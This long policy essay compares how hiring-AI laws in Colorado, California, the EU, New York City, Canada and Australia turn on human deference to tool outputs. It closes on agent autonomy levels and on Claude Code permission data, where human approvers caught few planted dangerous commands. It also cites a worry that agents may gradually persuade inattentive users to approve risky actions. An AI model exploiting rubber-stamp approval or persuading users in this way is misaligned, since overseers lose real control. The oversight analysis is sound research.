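CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, said Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human "retains full decision authority". That would have exempted such tools even if the human never used that authority. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organizations, by contrast, asked for stronger rules.

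Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19. The adopted text presumes influence when a tool produces a score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Employers can rebut this with evidence of what else the decision-maker considered, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree. Staney's account of the presumption does not mention the condition that the decision match the output. If the department removed that condition, the presumption also applies when the recruiter goes against the tool's output. That would address Crenshaw's complaint about penalizing agreement, but not in the way the Chamber wanted.

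### A reviewer who "does not default to the system output"

Under California's rules, an employer with an adequate human reviewer avoids the ADMT requirements. Colorado treats human review mainly as a remedy. If a covered tool materially influenced a rejection, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the employer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable.

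The reviewer needs authority to approve, change or override the decision, and training in how to conduct the review. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for a job applicant presumably means the application itself. She must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Finally, she must not "default to the system output".

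Few statutes come this close to mentioning deference explicitly. Crenshaw's letter describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That description omits the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting, the two conditions that a nominal reviewer would fail.

The ban on defaulting is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the tool has not necessarily defaulted to it. But an employer could comply fairly easily by withholding the score until the reviewer has formed a view, since the statute's definition does not require the employer to show it to her earlier.

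### When Colorado covers developers

An employer's duties depend on how its recruiters use a tool's output, which the developer cannot control. Colorado therefore uses a different test for developers. A developer owes the employer documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for materially influencing consequential decisions. The documentation must describe the tool's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and how to monitor the tool and review its output.

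Suppose a vendor sells scheduling software that also records how quickly applicants reply to messages, and an employer starts using those records to reject slow repliers. The employer is using covered ADMT. The vendor probably has no duties to the employer, because it never offered the software for that purpose.

Likewise, a company is not a developer under the law if its component ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. Under a rule added in the August draft, a firm that builds a hiring product on someone else's language model would have to obtain whatever documentation the law requires of the model's developer and pass it on.

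If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, Colorado divides fault between the developer and the employer, and holds the developer liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for. The law also voids contract terms that shift a party's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other party, so even a large vendor cannot require an employer to take on its share.

### California's SB 947 and primary reliance

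California has a separate law for current employees. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reported on October 1, 2026, that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It allows employers to use automated systems but requires human oversight when they discipline or fire people.

SB 7, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied "primarily" on a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files and managers' evaluations. If SB 947 also sets its threshold at primary reliance, that threshold is much higher than Colorado's. It would not cover a manager who gives a productivity score a quarter of the weight in a dismissal, but Colorado's first draft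 standard would.

Primary reliance is a sensible test for covering strong automation bias. A manager who reads the whole personnel file and then fires whoever has the lowest score has relied primarily on the score, however long she spent reading. But it is unclear how to compare a score with a file under this test. The primary factor could be the one the manager weighted most or the one she could not have done without, and these can differ. A rule like SB 7's also has an odd consequence. An employer that gathers other evidence and weighs it properly no longer relies primarily on the system, which is good for workers but means a compliant employer could always argue that the rule never applied to it.

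### The EU's exemption for systems that do not influence decisions

The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words as Colorado's law, but to exempt systems. An AI system for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, a system does not materially influence the outcome if it has no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

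A developer cannot rely on this general idea alone. It must also show that the system is meant for at least one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or spotting duplicate applications;
- improving work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing its language;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
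- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The developer makes this judgment itself and must document it before selling the system.

None of this exempts the hiring tool, because under Article 6(3) a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate people automatically, as a score for job applicants does. When the high-risk rules for recruitment begin to apply in December 2027, the trained model and the language model will be high-risk even if the recruiter ignores their scores. The rules still won't cover the spreadsheet, because it is not an AI system under the Commission's guidelines.

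### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible, which includes enabling overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it requires awareness of the bias without regulating the bias itself. Automation bias is also not a factor in the Act's risk classification, so a design that makes users especially likely to over-rely on a system does not make that system high-risk.

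Part of the problem is that Article 14 places the duty on developers alone, although employers control the working conditions that also affect deference. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. It does not mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it probably gives employers a similar duty.

They also see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as only a duty to give notice. A vendor could simply add a paragraph on automation bias to its manual. Similar warnings failed in the flight-simulator experiments, which suggests that this might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier would instead read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". They want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation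 bias.

A violation would be hard to prove because awareness is a mental state and one bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. A court may also have no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with. In one example, a developer sets a fairness target that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. An employer that interviews three of ten women and four of ten men misses this target, because the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The person overseeing the system may still judge the process fair, and it might also count as fair under EU discrimination law.

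Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the only viable proof for now is testimony from experts, who would check things such as the time stamps on decisions. That seems too pessimistic about testing, at least for large employers. They are right that re-enacting a past decision would be expensive, but an auditor can measure present behavior by planting invented applications with wrong scores. Although this could not prove that bias caused a particular rejection two years ago, it could show whether the employer's oversight works now, which is closer to what Article 14 requires.

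Overseers can also make the opposite error of rejecting good advice, and a developer that fears liability may design its product to encourage this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate this error so that humans keep making the decisions, but they note that some of the harm can fall on the people whom the decisions affect.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy that binds federal departments but not private companies, has the lowest threshold. It covers even technology that only assists an official's judgment, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone sign each decision. Departments place each system at one of four impact levels, which determines the requirements it must meet. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In California, by contrast, human involvement takes a system out of the rules.

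Amendments to Australia's Privacy Act impose a new disclosure duty from December 10, 2026. The duty applies when an organization arranges for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organization's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those they contribute to.

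The term "computer program" covers any technique, so all three versions of the hiring tool can qualify. A program that ranks applicants seems substantially and directly related to choosing among them, while one that books interview rooms does not. Programs in between, such as one that highlights keywords in a résumé, are harder to classify. Mistakes about these will do little harm, because the new duty only requires adding a description to a privacy policy. It does not require a notice to each applicant or give anyone a right to human review.

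### The thresholds from widest to narrowest

These laws apply to different organizations and decisions. Ranked only by how much influence a scoring tool must have before each one applies, they run roughly as follows:

1. Canada's directive: the output assists a decision.
2. The AI Act's high-risk category: any score that evaluates people for a listed use, however little influence it has, provided that the tool counts as AI. Other listed systems can escape by not influencing the outcome.
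3. Colorado, under the first draft standard: the output is more than a trivial factor.
4. Australia: the program does something substantially and directly related to the decision.
5. Colorado, under the second draft standard: the output is a substantial factor.
6. SB 947, if it follows the earlier bill: the employer relies primarily on the output.
7. California's ADMT rules: the employer uses the output without human involvement.

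The order in the middle of the list is uncertain, and the fourth and fifth could change places once regulators and courts interpret them. Most of the seven depend on how much the output mattered, but the last depends on what the reviewer did. Colorado's presumption makes its threshold wider in practice than its wording suggests, because an employer without records will often be unable to show that an output fell below it.

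### The hiring tool under each threshold

The two hiring tool examples show which thresholds an inspector could apply with ordinary records. In the first, the recruiter records her own decisions on 100 applicants, then changes 12 to match the tool. In the second, she rejects 792 of the 800 applicants below the pass mark and interviews 120 of the 200 above it, and nobody knows how carefully she read the files.

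The table does not account for limits on who and what each law covers. For example, SB 947 does not apply to hiring, so its row shows only whether the recruiter's reliance would be primary. The Colorado rows use the presumption in the August draft.

| Threshold | Reads first, then changes 12 of 100 | Rejects 792 of 800 low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Met | Met |
| AI Act, high-risk | Met, except by the spreadsheet | Met, except by the spreadsheet |
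| Colorado, first standard | Met for the 12 | Presumed for 912 of 1,000 |
| Australia | Probably met | Probably met |
| Colorado, second standard | Probably met for the 12 | Presumed for 912, but rebuttable if she studied the files |
| Primary reliance | Unclear | Unclear |
| California, no human involvement | Not met | Unclear until someone establishes what she read |

Colorado's first standard gives the clearest result for the first recruiter. The draft would presume influence in all 92 decisions that match the tool. Her earlier notes rebut the presumption for 80 of them, which leaves the 12 that the tool changed. Without those notes, the employer could not easily separate the 12 from the 80. Under the second standard, the 12 are still probably covered, because her own reading of those files had favored the opposite decision. The employer might reply that she reread the files and found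 that they supported the tool.

Whether she relied primarily on the tool depends on which decisions are counted. The tool determined 12 of her 100 decisions, but those 12 were 60 percent of the cases in which she and the tool differed, and in each of them it seems to have been the main reason for the result. A law that uses the word "primarily" should specify whether it refers to the individual decision or to the employer's general practice.

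The second recruiter's figure of 912 is the sum of the 792 low scorers she rejected and the 120 high scorers she interviewed. Only people who lose an opportunity receive a notice afterward, so the presumption would lead to 792 notices. If the adopted rule no longer requires the decision to match the output, the presumption applies to all 872 rejected applicants.

At that point, the employer may prefer to stop arguing about influence and send a notice to everyone it rejects. Notices take little work once a system can generate them. Human review takes more work. If every applicant asked for it, reviewing 872 files at five minutes each would take about 73 hours, though probably only a fraction will ask.

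## When declared use differs from actual reliance

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to audit certain hiring tools for bias if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves how large that part is. A few months after the law took effect, researchers looked for the audits and found them at 18 of 391 employers. They could not tell whether any of the other 373 had broken the law.

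### The trigger in Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law covers computational processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issue a simplified output, such as a score. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

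An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = share of the group scoring above the median / same share for the highest-scoring group

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75 percent of Hispanic men and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might violate other discrimination laws.

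In DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the agency defined "substantially assist or replace". An employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision substantially assists it, but the rule exempts the tool if two other criteria count for a third each. The rule also depends on technique, because a computer must at least partly determine the inputs and their weights. The spreadsheet in the hiring example is therefore exempt, however closely the recruiter follows it.

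An employer can also change its status without changing any decision. Suppose it combines the tool's score T with a recruiter's ratings of the résumé, R, and the interview, I:

total = 0.5T + 0.25R + 0.25I

The tool has the largest weight, so the law applies. Now the employer averages the two human ratings into a single "recruiter assessment", H = (R + I)/2, and writes the formula as:

total = 0.5T + 0.5H

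Every applicant gets the same total as before, but the tool no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can argue that it is exempt.

Stated weights can also be a poor guide to influence. Suppose the employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30 percent and the interview 70 percent. The tool's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but interviewers give nearly everyone similar marks, with a standard deviation of 4. The tool then typically shifts applicants' totals by 6 points and the interview by 2.8. If the two scores are unrelated, the tool accounts for about 82 percent of the variance in totals, even though the employer can truthfully say the interview counts for more than twice as much.

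A recruiter who works without a formula has no stated weights. If she reads every file and always follows the score, the score probably outweighs everything else, but only she could confirm that, and she may not know.

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, they spent up to thirty minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and emails to the employers turned up two more audits.

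| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

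An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have an audit that it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs, so the law affected some behavior. Some employers published statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but not relying solely on them is not enough for an exemption. One published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

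In the published audits, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private, because a single violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, while evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. An employer can therefore wait for its results and publish them if they are good or decide that the law does not apply if they are bad.

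More audits appeared later, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so these reports could represent most of them or very few.

### The comptroller's audit and its aftermath

New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors examined the period from July 2023 through June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". They found that 75 percent of their test complaint calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. They also repeated DCWP's review of the audits that 32 companies had published and found at least 17 potential problems, where DCWP had found one.

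Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published bias audits. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed defects in published audits, but it provides no evidence about employers that had decided they were exempt, the cases in which a deference test is most likely to fail.

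DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it was unlikely to see much, because it relied mainly on complaints and rejected applicants seldom know whether a tool scored them. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues believed the law did not allow DCWP to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it did.

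The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

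Better enforcement would help with employers that ignore the law. But when an employer claims an exemption, an investigator still has to find out how much weight its recruiters gave a score, and the employer may have no record of that.

### Quasi-automation and human oversight

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for including people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated decision process. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media content moderation. In each, the person's presence can take the system outside rules for automated decisions, even though the person has too little control to be fairly held responsible for the result. Wagner blames laws that treat either the human or the machine as the decision-maker, and he proposes criteria for judging whether the person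 has real agency.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews more than forty such policies. Some prohibit decisions made "solely" by algorithms, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposes that agencies instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

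Green's demand for evidence is sound, but the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, so a law should require a check of whether a particular employer's reviewers catch errors.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain why companies add reviewers who have little effect. Reviewers bring benefits that don't depend on how well they find mistakes. A reviewer can keep a product outside costly regulation. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff about sepsis, its team worked with regulators to ensure that it qualified as decision support instead of a diagnostic device. A reviewer can also take the blame for an error, a role that the researcher Madeleine Elish compares to a car's crumple zone. In the United States, including a person also makes it harder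 to challenge an official decision on procedural grounds.

Crootof and colleagues call the underlying error the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see a weakness in an algorithm, assume a person has the matching strength, and add a person to the process. But combining the two creates new problems. A careful recruiter may stop reading closely once a tool has ranked the files, so the two together can perform worse than their separate abilities would suggest.

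They would have lawmakers regulate the whole system of person and machine, as regulators do for railroads and nuclear reactors. Lawmakers would specify the person's role, such as correcting errors, explaining decisions or treating applicants with dignity, and then regulate the technology, the people and the organization to suit that role. For the hiring tool, this could mean limiting how many files a recruiter handles, hiding each score until she has read the file, and testing how many wrong scores she misses.

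This is a better way to judge human review than looking for a job title and a signature. A legislature still needs a scope rule, however, to define which combinations of people and machines it wants to regulate.

### Chatbots and the terms that forbid reliance

General-purpose chatbots create the widest gap between declared and actual use. OpenAI's terms of use effective December 2024 instruct users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. They also prohibit using output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, including employment, credit and housing decisions. A recruiter who pastes résumés into ChatGPT and follows its scores violates those terms.

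The terms don't affect whether the employer is covered. If the recruiter relies solely on the scores, Local Law 144 should apply just as it would to a purpose-built product. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment can take on the developer's duties, once those rules take effect. The developer is in a much better position, because tests based on intended use, such as the FDA's test for medical software and Colorado's test for developers, give a company a good defense if it has prohibited the use in question.

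People who ask a chatbot about their own lives have no employer between them and the developer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, 75 percent later reported following its advice. This figure measures how many people said they acted as advised, and some of them may already have had the same action in mind. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users treat such advice as mere information.

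Other evidence suggests that users often fail to take in what a chatbot tells them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group. This result is compatible with people following career advice, which is easier than extracting a diagnosis from a conversation. Together, the two findings suggest that a regulator should measure reliance separately for each kind of use.

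A disclaimer is weak evidence that people do not defer, since warnings had little effect in Skitka's flight simulator. If developers could avoid regulation with a sentence in their terms of use, the most widely used AI advisers would be among the easiest to exempt. But it would be equally crude to treat every chatbot as a medical device and a hiring tool because some users rely on it that way. A more workable rule would disregard a developer's ban on a use if the developer knows that users commonly ignore the ban and does not take reasonable steps to enforce it, such as having the model refuse to score job applicants.

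### Can developers know how buyers will defer?

A vendor cannot know how each customer's recruiters will behave, which is a good reason not to make its duties depend on that behavior. But a vendor can often predict how customers in general will behave, so this uncertainty is a weaker reason to ignore deference.

Lawmakers could base the vendor's duties on foreseeable reliance. Suppose a vendor hosts its hiring software for 500 employers and can see from its logs that recruiters at 450 of them open fewer than a tenth of the files with low scores. The vendor can reasonably expect the next customer's recruiters to do the same. A vendor with a new product has no such logs, but it can run a trial with a few dozen recruiters and some deliberately wrong scores. The AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when managing risks, although it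 uses this concept to set duties, not to classify systems as high-risk.

If the standard depends on what vendors know, they could stop checking how customers use their products. Wright and colleagues describe similar "deliberate ignorance" in environmental and public health regulation, where companies avoid learning facts that could create liability. The standard should therefore be what a competent vendor would have found out, even if the actual vendor did not. It should also be limited to how customers typically use the product. A spreadsheet company can foresee that some customer will use its product to rank applicants, but it would be unreasonable to regulate every spreadsheet for that reason.

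### Scope that changes with people's habits

Under a test of actual deference, a tool could move in and out of coverage as recruiters' trust in it changes. This is partly desirable, since a bad score is less dangerous to applicants when recruiters read the files. But an employer cannot hire an auditor, train staff and write notices for a law that applies in some months and not in others.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose the law covers an employer if its recruiters accept at least half of the 90 wrong scores that an auditor plants each year. An employer whose recruiters accept exactly half in the long run would move in and out of coverage almost at random. The legislature could instead start coverage at 60 percent and end it only when the rate falls below 40. If this employer starts outside the law, its chance of becoming covered by luck would then be only about 4 percent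 a year.

Two thresholds can be unfair, because two employers with the same rate can have different duties if one of them had a worse year in the past. A presumption of coverage may be simpler. The law would apply from the first day of use to any tool that scores applicants. An employer could gain an exemption only by producing evidence of independent review, and would have to renew it after a fixed period, such as two years. Changes in habits would then matter only when an employer sought or renewed an exemption, and all other employers would know in advance that they were covered.

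### Accurate tools that people rightly trust

People have good reason to follow an accurate tool, so a deference test may regulate the best products and exempt those nobody trusts. That seems backward only if the regulation is meant to penalize bad design.

Two hypothetical tools each assess 1,000 applicants. The first is right 95 percent of the time and recruiters always follow it, so 50 applicants get a wrong decision. The second is right 80 percent of the time, but recruiters catch 170 of its 200 errors and leave its correct assessments alone, so 30 applicants get a wrong decision. Real recruiters would also overturn some correct assessments, which could reverse the result. The example shows only that a more accurate tool can lead to more wrong decisions when nobody checks it. If many employers use the same tool, it may also reject the same applicant at all of them.

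The objection is much stronger against the duties a law imposes. Requiring a person to review every output of a very accurate tool could make decisions worse, and heavy paperwork could push employers back to recruiters working alone. As Wright and colleagues point out, no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers. An employer that replaced a fair tool with a biased recruiter would therefore have fewer legal duties, even though the change would harm its applicants.

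The best solution is to use deference to decide which duties an employer has, not whether the law applies. The law would cover all tools that score people for jobs. If recruiters nearly always follow a tool, the employer would have to show that it is accurate and fair, and keep checking. If recruiters make most of the decisions themselves, the employer would have to show that they catch the tool's errors. An employer whose recruiters rely on an excellent tool would then have to test it regularly, but wouldn't have to add a reviewer who doesn't improve the decisions. This is more complex than a single threshold, and a regulator would still need to measure deference, but if it measured wrongly, the employer would have the wrong duties rather than none.

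### Escaping by adding a reviewer

Adding a nominal reviewer is an easy way to escape a deference test, but New York's experience suggests that an employer may only need to conclude that its recruiters give enough weight to other factors.

A presumption of coverage makes it harder for an employer to understate its reliance on a tool, because the employer has to prove its claim. Requiring employers to log overrides would provide some of the proof, but a law should not exempt employers for reaching a particular override rate. Suppose a tool is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the employer tells its recruiter to override 5 percent of the results at random. She corrects about 5 mistakes and spoils about 45 correct results. The 50 logged overrides look like evidence of independent judgment, but about 40 more applicants get a wrong decision than if she had followed the tool every time.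 A useful log would also record her reasons, and an auditor would compare it with how well she catches planted errors.

Lawmakers can also remove the incentive to add a reviewer just to avoid regulation. A New York State bill introduced in January 2026 would prohibit employers from making employment decisions with an automated system unless a person meaningfully reviews its output first, according to BillTrack50's *NY A09601* (2026). Applicants could also request a human review after an adverse decision. Because the bill would require covered employers to provide human review, adding a reviewer would not exempt them. A nominal reviewer could still satisfy a careless inspector, but the employer would still have to meet the bill's other requirements, including notice to applicants.

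Null compliance needs a separate remedy, because a regulator cannot test claims it never sees. A city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short public statement naming the product and the reason for any exemption it claims. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included a similar requirement for developers that judged a listed system not to be high-risk. Under this rule, the 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them would have had to say publicly whether they used a tool and why it was exempt. DCWP could then have drawn its 32 companies from those claiming exemptions instead of those that had already published audits.

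An employer could still hide its tool by filing nothing. But it would then be concealing a purchase, which a vendor's invoice can prove, rather than making a claim about how much weight a recruiter gave the tool's score.

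## Systems that act without asking

Suppose the company connects its hiring tool to its email, its calendar and several job sites, and has it find candidates, screen them, send rejections and book interviews. The tool is now an AI agent, and a candidate can be rejected without anyone reading a score. Lawmakers wrote deference tests mainly for advisory tools, so the tests may not work for systems that act on their own.

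### Five levels of autonomy

Definitions of an agent differ over whether it must act without permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the term for software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, so a recruiting tool that asks for approval before sending each email still counts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to systems that act "without a human approving each action", so the same tool is an agent only when approvals are turned off. Legislators have mostly avoided the question. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act never defines "agent", although an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

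Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. An agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and few ways to do damage, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role, and the hiring agent could operate at any of them.

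| Level and user's role | What the hiring agent does | What the recruiter can defer to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Scores a candidate or drafts an email when she asks | Each score or draft |
| 2. Collaborator | Screens some candidates while she reads others; she can edit its work or take over | Its finished assessments |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and runs the search, and asks for her preferences along the way | Its plan, and its choice of what to ask her |
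| 4. Approver | Runs the search and stops only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential | Its requests for approval |
| 5. Observer | Rejects and schedules candidates by itself; she can read the log or shut it down | Nothing, once it is running |

At Level 1 the recruiter is in the same position as before. By Level 3 she may be deferring without knowing it, because the agent chooses which questions reach her. If it asks whether she prefers retail or hotel experience but never asks whether a career break should count against someone, the agent has settled the question of career breaks for her. At Level 4, Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" and about agents that gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

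*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy scales based on how well an agent performs tasks, on the agent's role and on the user's role. Scales based on the user's role suit a deference test best, because they describe how much of the judgment a person keeps. Companies can use such scales too. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

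Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Evaluators would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as Level 5. Otherwise, a user would give it more and more help until it succeeded, and the help it needed would determine its level. This would be a poor basis for a scope rule, because a regulator needs to know what an agent does without asking, whether or not it does it well. A hiring agent that never asks for help and does its job badly would fail the first round and could get a low level, yet candidates have more to fear from it than from a competent one.

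### Why full delegation is the easy case

An employer that turns on a Level 5 agent has decided in advance to follow it for every candidate, which is the limiting case of deference. The override rate is zero by design, rather than because a recruiter accepts every score, so nobody needs to time a recruiter's reading or plant errors to establish it.

Tests based on whether a machine replaced a human decision therefore easily cover this agent. It has no human reviewer who could meet California's or the UK's standard for human involvement, and under Colorado's law its output is the whole decision, not one influence on it. The FDA's exemption for software that advises professionals would not cover a medical agent that ordered a drug by itself.

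Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result for the EU. They describe a recruitment agent that screens and ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections, and conclude that it is high-risk under the AI Act and also raises questions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. Its internal design matters little, since most agents are language models connected to tools. British regulators are also applying existing rules to agents. According to Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, the ICO's draft guidance applies the UK's human-involvement test to them. The ICO announced in May 2026 that it would write guidance specifically on agents.

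Deference tests have more trouble at Levels 3 and 4, where a person is present and has something to approve.

### How people approve agents' requests

The best data on approvals come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

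Most of the commands are probably safe, so an approval rate of 97 percent does not prove deference. Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

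A gap this large is hard to dismiss, even though the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells a product that is more useful when it runs unattended. The testers refused only 6 commands that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Any law that exempts a system because a person approves its actions would treat the testers' approvals as a safeguard and ignore the automated check, which worked far better. The result may not carry over to hiring, because the check looks for destructive or irreversible commands, and nobody has shown that a similar program would detect an unfair rejection. Developer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval lead people to click "OK" without thinking, but points out that the check still missed 11 percent of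 the dangerous commands.

People scrutinize an agent's plans more than its individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans more often need changing, but users also have more reason to form an opinion about a plan. A recruiter would probably think harder about a one-page explanation of whom the agent will reject and why than about the four-hundredth rejection email. If a law counts approval as human involvement, it should consider what the person approved.

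People can also supervise an agent without approving its actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. A test that counted approvals would wrongly treat someone who clicks through every request as involved and someone who watches closely without approving each action as absent.

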